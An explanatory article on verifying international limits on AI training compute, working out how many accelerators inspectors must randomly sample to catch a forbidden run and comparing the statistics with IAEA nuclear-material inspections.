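# How many accelerators must inspectors read to catch a large training run in a data center?

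## What inspectors read, and how a training run translates into a number of chips

Verification of AI training means checking, for a government or an international body, that nobody has trained an AI model in breach of an agreed rule. Most proposals start from the hardware. Developers train large models on AI accelerators ("chips" for short), which are processors specialized for AI work, such as NVIDIA's H100. A large model needs thousands of them running together for weeks or months. The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers it used. This measure is crude, but models trained with more operations have generally been more capable, and a number is easy to write into a treaty. The rule can therefore set a compute threshold, H, and either ban training runs above H FLOP or require developers to declare them first.

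Nobody can check such a rule from outside the building. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a harmless one, and that the two differ at most in code and data. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) says that self-reporting by developers cannot replace outside oversight. Shavit proposes that the operator declare its chips and that inspectors read the usage records of a few chosen at random, and he gives a formula for how many to read.

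Suppose a facility has N chips, D of which took part in the forbidden run, and inspectors read n of the N. Sampling is worth considering because the inspectors need to find only one of the D chips, whose record leads to the whole run. Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At exactly that rate, checking every chip in a 100,000-chip facility would take 100 inspectors a year.

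### Reading one chip

A reading in Shavit's design has three steps. The inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one on the list, to confirm that it is the right chip and that the operator has not sold it. The inspector then reads the log of what the chip has been doing, and finally examines the chip for signs that someone has tampered with the logging. The inspector can do this inside the data center, or the operator can remove the server's storage and ship the server to a neutral site, which may suit an operator who does not want foreign inspectors on the premises.

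The inspector wants weight snapshots from the log. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many of them to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece and updates it at every step of training. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would briefly freeze the chip, copy its piece, and compute a hash, a short string of characters that, for practical purposes, only that exact piece could produce. The operator keeps the copy, and the hash is stored in the log. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it in advance could load a harmless model's weights just before the snapshot.

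Inspectors can't tell the size of a run from a snapshot alone. The operator must also supply a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model that produced the snapshot. The same data and settings lead to nearly the same weights, and Shavit thinks it plausible, though there is no proof, that nobody could fabricate a second transcript ending in the same snapshot. The inspectors test the transcript and then use it to calculate how many FLOP the run used.

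An operator trying to hide a training run would reveal it by handing over an honest transcript, and a false transcript should fail the test. Refusing to provide one counts as a sign of guilt, much as it would in a financial audit. The tamper check is meant to catch an operator that instead disables logging on the chips it uses. The transcript test is probably the weakest part of this scheme. Shavit presents it as an open research problem, and simply repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original.

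Inspectors visit in person, although chips could in principle send their logs remotely. The operator has unlimited physical access to the chips, and hardware security specialists assume that an attacker with such access can eventually defeat a chip's protections. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from someone who examines it afterwards.

### Where such inspections stand in late 2026

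No regime carries out inspections of this kind, though many have been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of where chips are.

Diplomacy between the United States and China has not yet put inspectors in data centers. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, The Straits Times described an agenda of shared testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). At Shenzhen the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI,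 but neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is also unclear whether the two governments want a limit for inspectors to check. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might be out of reach (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

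Visiting a data center and reading its accelerators are separate technical steps. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras right away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, and lists the amount of labor as its main drawback.

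A log that an inspector can trust is much further off. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include chips that log traces of their own activity among six possible layers of verification, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based layers until research advances substantially. More than a year later, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research, testing and talks with authorities and industry. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, gave a more optimistic forecast that rules on AI in data centers could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort.

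The closest existing practice is export control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces limits on where AI chips may go. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a small budget and outdated technology were holding back its checks as of July 2026. Those checks concern who ends up with a chip, which is much easier to establish than what the chip computed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a system closer to reading the chips, in which companies would regularly report how they use their computing power and outside auditors would verify the reports.

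Some people working on verification would rather check that chips only run existing models (inference) and train nothing than check a FLOP limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying entirely on that approach, while granting that enforcing a limit on training is arguably technically harder. A limit would allow training below it to continue.

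### From FLOP to chips

The rule gives inspectors H, in FLOP. To choose a sample size they need D, in chips. If one chip delivers a FLOP per day and the run lasts T days, each chip contributes a × T, and the run needs

D = H / (a × T)

chips. Take H = 10²⁵ FLOP, a size at which the EU's AI Act already attaches extra duties to a model. Shavit puts the peak speed of an H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a utilization of 40 percent. A day has 86,400 seconds, which makes a about 3.46×10¹⁹ FLOP per day. The run then takes about 289,000 chip-days of work, and spread over 90 days that comes to about 3,215 H100s.

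D moves in proportion to H. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same terms takes about 32,150 chips, and one of 10²⁴ takes about 322. Utilization and run length work the other way, and they matter a lot. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s:

| Sustained speed per chip | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10¹⁴ FLOP/s (20% of peak) | 19,290 | 6,430 | 3,215 | 1,585 |
| 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s (40% of peak) | 9,645 | 3,215 | 1,608 | 793 |
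| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (100% of peak) | 3,858 | 1,286 | 643 | 317 |

The same amount of training can thus involve anything from about 300 chips to about 19,000. A run on fewer chips is harder for inspectors to catch with a random sample. If they plan for 3,215 participating chips but the operator has managed to run at full speed on 1,286, their sample will be too small. If they instead assume fewer chips than the run uses, they only read more chips than they had to. Shavit therefore assumes full utilization throughout, although no operator achieves it. On that assumption, a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would occupy ten H100s for a year.

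The operator can raise utilization only so far, but can choose how long the run lasts. Extending it from 90 days to a year cuts D from 3,215 to 793 at the same speed per chip. This delays the model by nine months and exposes the run to more rounds of inspection. Still, inspectors would do well to plan for the longest run they find believable rather than the typical one.

Faster chips also reduce D. Shavit represents later hardware with a chip three times as fast as an H100, which would lower D from 3,215 to about 1,072. N and D must both count physical chips, because those are what an inspector samples. Analysts often convert mixed hardware into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, but this conversion is suited to comparing facilities, not to sampling.

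The formula also assumes that the run stays on one set of chips in one place. Rotating the work among different chips would help inspectors, because it would leave traces on more than D of them. Splitting the run between sites would hinder inspectors, because each site would hold only part of D. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. At that size, the 10²⁶ run above would fit into seven sites.

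These quantities can also be used for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the operator documents what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. With the figures above, the unexplained remainder would have to stay below 289,000 chip-days to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator must therefore explain nearly everything the facility does, whereas sampling requires an explanation only for the chips drawn.

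### What the draw assumes

All the sample sizes below assume that the list of chips is complete, that inspectors draw from it at random, and that the operator cannot predict which chips they will draw. They also assume that inspectors draw chips individually, not by server or rack, so every possible set of n chips is equally likely.

The first condition is the most worrying. Shavit concedes that some chips would have to be exempt from logging, at least for now, because the same hardware also does things like climate modeling and nobody can reliably distinguish such work from AI training. Whole facilities may also be missing from the list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and found those housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They add that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts,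 or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 3,215 H100s is about a third of that size.

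## A run on one percent of a 100,000-chip facility: the basic calculation

Suppose a facility has N = 100,000 accelerators and a forbidden run used D = 1,000 of them, or 1 percent. At the earlier example's rate of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 1,000 H100s need about 289 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose also that reading a chip used in the run always reveals the run and that reading any other chip never raises a false alarm, although real readings would be less reliable.

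Inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of catching this run have to read 298 chips, about 0.3 percent of the facility. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year, one inspector would need less than four months.

### Drawing chips one at a time

The first chip that inspectors draw is innocent with probability 99,000/100,000, or 0.99. If it is innocent, 99,999 chips remain, of which 98,999 are innocent, so the second is innocent with probability 98,999/99,999, a hair below 0.99. The chance that both are innocent is the product of the two fractions. Every further draw multiplies in another fraction, with one less on the top and one less on the bottom. After n draws, the chance that inspectors have missed the run is

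β = (N−D)/N × (N−D−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−D−n+1)/(N−n+1)

Counting gives the same answer in a more compact form. Write C(N, n) for the number of different sets of n chips that inspectors could draw from N. All these sets are equally likely, and C(N−D, n) of them contain no participating chip, so

β = C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric probability. It is exact, but there is no simple way to solve it for n, so a computer has to try different values of n until β drops below the target. Wendelberger uses the same expression in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* to decide how many items a nuclear laboratory should remeasure.

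The arithmetic gets much easier if we pretend that inspectors put each chip back before drawing the next. Every draw then has the same 0.99 chance of turning up an innocent chip, and

β = (1 − D/N)ⁿ

This is the binomial approximation. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln β = n × ln(1 − D/N), and therefore

n = ln β / ln(1 − D/N)

*Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, follows the same steps for detecting violations in the food supply. For a 1 percent share and β = 0.05, the formula divides −2.9957 by −0.01005 and gives 298.07, which inspectors round up to 299 chips.

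| Chance of catching a run on 1% of chips | Binomial | Exact, 1,000 of 100,000 chips | Exact, 10 of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 230 | 229 | 205 |
| 95% | 299 | 298 | 258 |
| 99% | 459 | 458 | 368 |

For the large facility, the exact formula requires one fewer reading than the binomial in each case. If the first 298 readings all miss the run, the fraction of unread chips outside it falls only from 0.99 to 0.98997. With 298 readings, the chance of a miss is 5.004 percent under the binomial formula and 4.98 percent under the exact one, which happen to fall on either side of the 5 percent target.

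Each tenfold cut in β requires about 229 readings, so raising the chance of detection from 90 to 99 percent takes as many readings as reaching 90 percent, and reaching 99.9 percent takes 688 in total. The first reading adds one percentage point to the chance of detection, and the 300th adds about a twentieth of a point.

Most of the worked cases here use 95 percent, which is a convention. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for checking plant shipments for pests, describes 95 percent as common and warns that very high levels quickly become difficult to achieve. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service suggests a stricter level where inspections are frequent. Its *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* gives the example of a shipment that arrives 100 times a month. Inspectors could miss up to five infected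 shipments a month at 95 percent, but only one at 99 percent. An agency with many data centers to visit has the same reason to aim above 95 percent.

### A closed formula for the exact answer

Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* shows that a computer can now easily calculate exact sample sizes, even when the test sometimes gives wrong results. A formula is still useful because it shows what determines the sample size.

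To get one, follow the D participating chips instead of the n draws, and ask whether each of them escapes the sample. The first escapes with probability (N−n)/N. If it does, the second escapes with probability (N−n−1)/(N−1), and so on through D fractions. Their product has to equal the β from before, since it is the chance of the same event. The fractions are all close to one another, so we can replace every one of them with the middle one:

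β ≈ (1 − n / (N − (D−1)/2))ᴰ

This one can be solved for n:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D−1)/2)

For the 100,000-chip facility, 0.05^(1/1000) is 0.997009, so the first bracket is 0.002991. The second bracket is 99,500.5. Their product, 297.6, rounds up to 298. For 10 participating chips among 1,000, the brackets are 0.2589 and 995.5, and their product, 257.7, rounds up to 258. Both results match the exact sample sizes in IPPC's tables.

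The formula was in use before computers were common. The root was then the hardest part to calculate, so the Sandia Corporation report *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling* tabulates the first bracket for values of D up to 11,000. Plant inspectors in North America now get the whole formula in a spreadsheet.

NAPPO's *Step-by-step Instructions for Using the Sample Size Calculator* describes D as a percentage, but the formula works only if D is a count. In the manual's example, a 10 percent infestation in 1,000 boxes, the formula gives a sample of 29 boxes only with D = 100. IPPC lists 28 for the same case because 28 boxes give a 94.99 percent chance of detection, which its table rounds to 95.

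### When the difference matters

The binomial formula depends only on the share, D/N, so it gives 299 for 10 chips among 1,000 just as it does for 1,000 among 100,000. In the small facility, that is 41 more readings than inspectors need, because each nonparticipating chip they set aside noticeably raises the share of participating chips among those that remain. After 250 nonparticipating draws, the 10 participating chips are among 750, or 1.33 percent. Inspectors who read 299 chips would have a 97 percent chance of catching the run.

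The binomial formula's accuracy depends on the size of the sample relative to the facility. IPPC accepts the formula when the sample is under 5 percent of the lot, and *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012), a collection written for animal health, allows it up to 10 percent. For a run on 1 percent of the chips, a facility of 6,000 chips is just inside IPPC's limit, and the exact calculation gives a sample of 291 chips. A facility of 3,000 is just inside Sergeant's limit, and the exact calculation gives 284.

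The binomial formula never underestimates the number of readings needed, but in very small facilities it can give a number larger than the number of chips. If 2 chips out of 200 took part in the run, the formula gives 299 readings, while the exact answer is 155.

The binomial formula is usually accurate enough for the large data centers that matter most to a compute threshold. It becomes too inaccurate when D is so small that inspectors have to read a substantial share of the accelerators, which can happen in very large facilities as well as small ones.

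### The sample depends on the share

The binomial formula gives these sample sizes for other shares:

| Share of chips in the run | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection | Shortcut for 95%, 3N/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 30 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,000 |

Five readings are enough to catch an operator who puts half the facility on a forbidden run. Below about 10 percent, a share one-tenth as large needs a sample ten times as large. For a given share, the total number of chips hardly matters. For a 1 percent share, IPPC's exact sample size is 294 for a lot of 10,000 and 298 for a lot of 100,000 or more.

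The last column is a shortcut that anyone can do in their head:

n ≈ 3N/D

The 3N/D shortcut works because a sample of that size contains, on average, three participating chips. When participating chips are a small share of the facility, the chance of drawing none is about e⁻³, or 4.98 percent. The multiplier is therefore 3 for 95 percent detection, 2.3 for 90 percent, and 4.6 for 99 percent. The shortcut slightly overestimates the required sample, which is safer for inspectors than underestimating it.

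An error in D, the number of chips the run uses, matters far more than the choice between the binomial and exact formulas, which changes the required sample by only one reading. In a 100,000-chip facility, 299 readings would almost certainly catch the 10²⁵ FLOP run if it used 3,215 chips for 90 days. If the operator instead used 793 chips for a year, the chance of detection would be about 91 percent. If the operator also kept every chip at its peak speed, 317 chips would be enough, and the chance would fall to 61 percent. Inspectors would then need to read about 940 chips for a 95 percent chance of detection.

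The location of the participating chips does not matter as long as inspectors draw chips individually. It does matter if they read whole servers, because a real run would probably fill whole servers and racks. Suppose servers hold eight chips each and the run fills 125 of the facility's 12,500 servers. Inspectors who read every chip in 38 servers read 304 chips but make only 38 independent draws, which gives them a 32 percent chance of catching the run. To reach 95 percent they would have to open 295 servers, and reading one chip from each would work as well as reading all eight. IPPC recommends dividing a lot into parts and sampling from every part when infested units are likely to be close together, and inspectors could do the same with the rows of a data center.

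### Why a fixed percentage protects unevenly

"Inspect 1 percent of the chips" sounds like a fair rule, and it is simpler to write into an agreement than a formula. But it gives very different protection in different facilities:

| Chips in the facility | Chips read under a 1% rule | Chance of catching a run on 1% of chips | Smallest run caught with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.6% | 258 chips (25.8%) |
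| 10,000 | 100 | 63.6% | 294 chips (2.9%) |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 298 chips (0.3%) |

In the smallest facility, an operator could use a quarter of the chips for a forbidden run and still have about a 5 percent chance of escaping detection. In the largest, inspectors would read more than three times as many chips as they need to catch a run on 1 percent of the facility.

IPPC finds the same pattern when inspectors sample 2 percent of the units in a shipment and a tenth of the units are infested. They detect the infestation in 19 percent of 100-unit shipments and 99.8 percent of 3,000-unit shipments.

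The last column of the table hardly changes, however, if we count chips instead of percentages. The number of participating chips and the number of chips read are interchangeable in the exact formula, so 258 and 298 appear again here. Reading a fixed percentage of chips therefore gives roughly equal protection against a run on a fixed *number* of chips, whatever the size of the facility.

APHIS gives a livestock example of this, using a test that detects 86 percent of infected animals. Finding at least one of 10 infected animals takes 59 tests in a herd of 200 and 300 tests in a herd of 1,000, or about 30 percent of the herd in each case. If a tenth of the herd is infected, 33 tests are enough for a herd of 1,000 or 100,000.

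The right rule depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids using more than a given share of any facility for a certain purpose, inspectors should read the same number of chips at every facility. A compute threshold instead limits the number of chips, for a given kind of chip and length of run.

### What a clean sample shows

The shortcut also works in reverse. If inspectors read n chips and find nothing, they can be 95 percent confident that the share of participating chips is below 3/n. With 300 chips, that limit is 1 percent. Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, as a reminder that the risk is not necessarily zero. They give the rule for samples larger than 30.

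The facility could therefore still be hosting a training run. At this level of confidence, 300 clean readings are compatible with up to 992 participating chips, and 992 H100s could complete the 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 292 days.

epiR, a software package for epidemiologists, includes functions for estimating the probability of "disease freedom", but its documentation concedes that a more correct label would be the probability that disease is below a chosen level. Showing that there is none at all would take a perfect test of every animal. The same goes for chips.

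"95 percent confidence" means that if 1 percent or more of the chips had taken part, inspectors would draw a sample this clean at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that no such run took place. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of methods for showing that herds or countries are free of a cattle disease, distinguish the chance that a survey detects an infection that is present from the chance that there is no infection, given that the survey detected none. Inspectors can calculate the first from N, D and n before they visit. For the second, they also need an estimate of how likely a violation was before the inspection.

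Bayes' rule connects the two. Call the probability of a run before the inspection s. A clean result can come about because there was a run and the sample missed it, with probability s × β, or because there was no run, with probability 1 − s. The probability of a run after a clean inspection is therefore

s × β / (s × β + 1 − s)

If an agency starts with a 10 percent suspicion and uses β = 0.05, the numerator is 0.005 and the denominator is 0.905, so a clean result lowers the suspicion to 0.55 percent. Equivalently, if the agency has the same 10 percent suspicion about each of 1,000 facilities, 100 of them hide a run on 1 percent of their chips, and inspections catch 95 of those. Five of the 905 facilities with a clean result are still hiding a run.

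The same inspection leaves a very different suspicion behind if the agency started from a different one:

| Suspicion before | After 230 clean readings (β = 0.10) | After 299 (β = 0.05) | After 459 (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 0.99% |
| 90% | 47% | 31% | 8.3% |

The standard sample should not reassure an agency that has good intelligence that a run took place. If the agency starts out 90 percent sure, a clean result at "95 percent confidence" still leaves it 31 percent sure. Sergeant rearranges the formula to give the detection probability needed to reach a level of suspicion the agency will accept. Getting from 90 percent down to 1 percent requires cutting the chance of missing the run, β, to about 0.0011, which takes 676 clean readings. The agency would do better to choose the acceptable level before the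 visit, to avoid arguing about it afterward.

Nobody knows s, and two governments that distrust each other will not agree on it. A treaty can also specify a sample size much more easily than a degree of suspicion. These are good reasons to write β into the rules instead of s. But anyone who decides what to do after a clean inspection still relies on some value of s.

There is also no neutral value to fall back on. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines the priors (starting assumptions) that statisticians use when they want to assume as little as possible. When the data contain no events, these priors give conflicting answers, and the usual ones put half their weight on rates above 50 percent. Such a prior would not be neutral for a data center, because it would assume a 50 percent chance that more than half the chips took part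 in the forbidden run.

The main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such reactions at 1.8 percent. The old agent causes them in 0.15 percent of patients. If doctors assume at the start that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one, the upper limit is 0.11 percent, a sixteenth of the first figure.

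Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as the best estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disease. An estimate that drew on what experts knew about the test gave 5.3 percent, so the seemingly cautious choice had made the danger look smaller. An inspector's "below 1 percent" is also an upper limit, and it would be a mistake to report it as a finding that about 1 percent of the chips took part.

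The probability that a run is under way also rises after a clean inspection, because the operator can start a new one. If the agency estimates a 2 percent chance of a new run before its next visit, the probability goes from 0.55 percent to about 2.5 percent. A second clean inspection of the same size lowers it to 0.13 percent. Sergeant also adjusts for new introductions of animal diseases, which can enter a herd between surveys.

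Meletis and colleagues describe another way to choose the sample size. The agency multiplies the chance of missing a violation by the cost of its consequences, adds the cost of the inspections, and picks the sample size with the lowest total. Estimates for cattle disease can start from market prices. The cost of missing a forbidden training run is much harder to estimate, so in practice a negotiated β seems more likely.

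All the percentages in the table depend on the assumption that a guilty operator would have used 1,000 chips. If the suspected run used only 100 of the 100,000 chips, the 299 readings would miss it 74 percent of the time, and a clean result would lower a 10 percent suspicion only to 7.6 percent.

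## Nuclear material inspections: the same calculation in established use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has chosen samples in much this way for more than four decades. Its inspectors visit nuclear facilities, mostly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and check that the uranium and plutonium the operator has recorded are still there. A plant can hold thousands of containers, so the inspectors sort them into groups of similar items (strata), measure a random sample from each, and compare the results with the operator's records. Burr (2016) calls this zero-defect sampling, because a sample passes only if inspectors find no falsified item in it.

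### From kilograms to items

The calculation starts from a goal amount, M, which is usually one "significant quantity". The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

If the items in a stratum contain x kg each on average, an operator who wants M has to empty at least

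D = M/x

of them, rounded up. The inspectors then measure

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

items, again rounded up. This is the closed formula for the 100,000-chip facility without its small correction to N.

The IAEA (1982) gives two examples in a technical manual, both for a 95 percent detection probability. In the first, a stratum at a reactor fuel plant has 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. D is therefore 75, and inspectors must sample 470 items, about 4 percent of the stratum. In the second, a stratum has 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium each, and the goal amount is 8 kg. The IAEA used the unrounded D of 21.3, which gives a sample of 48 containers. The current rule rounds D up to 22, which reduces the sample to 46.

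The manual also allows for a clever operator who does not behave as the formula expects, by treating the problem as a game in which the inspector and the diverter each choose their best strategy. The sample sizes hardly change, with the 470 items rising to 479.

### How high the IAEA aims

The IAEA's glossary lists 20 percent (low), 50 percent (medium) and 90 percent (high) as common detection levels. The high level is below the 95 percent that is conventional elsewhere, and the real chance of detection can be lower if the instrument misses a falsified item.

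The agency used to choose the level by type of facility, whatever the country. Its Safeguards Criteria, written between 1988 and 1995, set how often and how thoroughly to check each type. Now it identifies the plausible routes by which a particular country could obtain one significant quantity. It ranks the steps on those routes by importance and sets a target for each step, such as a required chance of detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within a given time. The targets determine the frequency and size of inspections.

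This analysis leaves out any judgment about whether the country intends to cheat, so the IAEA doesn't have to estimate how likely cheating is. But the agency can check some facilities less intensively in a country where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

Used reactor fuel sits in a pond for years before the operator seals it into dry casks, where inspectors can no longer easily measure it. The IAEA therefore requires a high detection probability before this transfer, according to Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*.

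### Two items among 500

Samples in nuclear inspections are often a large share of the stock. In *Inventory Sampling*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory training exercise on insider theft, trainees calculate how many of 500 items to check for a 90 percent chance of detection when two defective items make up the goal quantity. The formula gives 500 × (1 − √0.1), or 342 items, which is 68 percent of the stock.

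The same formula gives very different answers for a data center:

| Stock | Items, N | Falsified items or participating chips, D | Readings for 90% | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel, 9 kg of plutonium per assembly | 500 | 1 | 450 | 90% |
| Oak Ridge exercise | 500 | 2 | 342 | 68% |
| Spent fuel, 2 kg of plutonium per assembly | 2,500 | 4 | 1,095 | 44% |
| Uranium items in the 1982 manual | 12,000 | 75 | 363 | 3% |
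| Data center, 1,000-chip run | 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | 0.23% |
| Data center, 3,215-chip run | 100,000 | 3,215 | 72 | 0.07% |

Because the share depends only on D and β, inspectors would also have to read 68 percent of the stock, or 68,378 chips, to find a run on two chips among 100,000. A large training run is easy to find by sampling because it needs thousands of chips, while a bomb's worth of plutonium can fit in a single fuel assembly. When D is 1, the share inspectors must check equals the detection probability they want.

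Even a small sample can take a long time to inspect. Krieger and colleagues estimate that an experienced inspector would need about 53 hours of measurement for the 2,500-assembly pond, not counting instrument setup. At Shavit's minimum rate of 1,000 chips a year, one inspector would need nearly four weeks to read 72 chips.

The measurements fit into 53 hours because most of them are quick and crude. One device takes three seconds per assembly but detects a removal only if all the fuel pins are gone. A second takes a minute and can detect when about 30 percent are missing. The third can detect a single missing pin but takes seven minutes, including the time to move the assembly into it. Inspectors use all three because the operator could take four whole assemblies, one pin from each of 384, or anything in between. The plan must also be strong enough for the difficult case in which the operator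 takes 28 of the 96 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just too few for the second device to detect.

The IAEA assumes the operator takes the same amount from every falsified item. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, simulated an operator who instead took 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10. A plan designed for a 50 percent chance of detection caught this operator about 91 percent of the time. In this one case, mixing the amounts was a poor strategy.

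### How accurate the formula is

In 2016, IAEA statisticians Krieger and Burr checked the agency's formula against the exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*. The exact sample size was either the same or up to three items smaller in every case relevant to safeguards. The exact version is slightly harder to compute, and they recommend it mainly where measurements are expensive.

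The gap is small because leaving out the correction to N adds at most −(ln β)/2 readings before rounding, which is about 1.2 at 90 percent, 1.5 at 95 percent and 2.3 at 99 percent. For the run on 1,000 of 100,000 chips at 95 percent, the IAEA formula gives 300 readings and the exact calculation gives 298.

The IAEA's formula always errs toward too many readings, but Wendelberger warns that other approximations used in auditing nuclear material can give samples that are too small.

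### When items are not alike

A bigger source of error is x, the content of an item. The formula assumes that every item in a stratum has the average content. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) calls this assumption generally invalid to some extent and derives adjusted sample sizes for strata with uneven contents. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) considers an operator who empties as few items as possible. If contents vary, inspectors do not know D exactly, so the necessary sample size is also uncertain.

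Suppose a few assemblies in the 2,500-assembly pond hold 2.7 kg of plutonium instead of 2. Three of them are then enough for 8 kg. With the planned 1,095 readings, inspectors would catch the operator about 82 percent of the time instead of 90, and they would need 1,340 readings to get back to 90 percent.

Data centers with several kinds of chips have the same problem. In a facility with 95,000 H100s and 5,000 chips that are three times as fast, a run that needs 3,215 H100s could use just 1,072 of the fast chips instead. A random sample of 72 chips from the whole facility would catch that run only 54 percent of the time. Planning for 1,072 participating chips would raise the sample to 215.

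Inspectors can take fewer readings if they treat each kind of chip as a separate stratum and calculate its sample size as if the whole run were on that kind. This gives 69 of the H100s and 11 of the fast chips, or 80 readings in total. The chance of detection is then at least 90 percent wherever the operator puts the run.

The chance of detection also stays at 90 percent if the operator divides the run between the two kinds. The 1982 manual shows why. If an operator takes a third of the goal amount from one stratum and the rest from another, the chance of missing the first part is β^(1/3) and the chance of missing the second is β^(2/3). Multiplying them gives β, the same as the chance of missing the whole amount if it all came from one stratum. In the manual's example of a plant with seven strata, the operator's chance of escaping detection is between 4.3 and 4.9 percent for each of three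 ways of dividing 1,500 kg of uranium among the strata.

The same reasoning applies to a run split between data centers. Splitting helps the operator if inspectors visit only one site, or if they size each site's sample for a run that is entirely there and then judge each site alone. It doesn't help if they size every site's sample that way and count a hit at any site as detection.

### Where the comparison breaks down

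The compute threshold corresponds to the goal amount, and the number of FLOP that one chip contributes to the run corresponds to x. Unlike the amount of plutonium in a fuel assembly, a chip's contribution grows the longer it runs. If an operator stretches the 3,215-chip run to a year, it needs only 793 chips, and inspectors must sample 290 chips instead of 72 for a 90 percent chance of detection.

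The evidence is also different. Removed plutonium stays missing until somebody puts it back, so inspectors who miss the loss this year can still find it by measuring the same container next year. The Oak Ridge trainees rely on this when they calculate how many inventories give a 99.9 percent chance of detection. They need three inventories with a 90 percent chance each, or ten with a 50 percent chance each. A chip that has finished a training run is physically the same as one that never took part, so inspectors can tell them apart only by their records.

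In another part of the exercise, checking every serial number, seal and location reveals a stolen container, but not the theft of 100 grams from a container whose seal the thief then repairs. Weighing the container would reveal that theft. If the thief replaces the 100 grams with something inert, inspectors have to measure the material itself. The trainees practice with candy in small bottles, and can find the substitute only by eating it. A chip used for a forbidden run would pass every check of this kind, because its serial number would be right and nothing would be missing.

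The IAEA's inspectors can also bring their own instruments, so they can measure nuclear material without relying on the operator's records. Chip inspectors cannot independently measure what a chip did in the past, so they depend on a log that has stayed in the operator's building.

A country can borrow nuclear material from another plant while inspectors are visiting and return it afterward, so the IAEA sometimes inspects several facilities at once. An intact log is better evidence than a full container in this respect, because it still contains the old entries even if the operator cleans up the data center before a visit.

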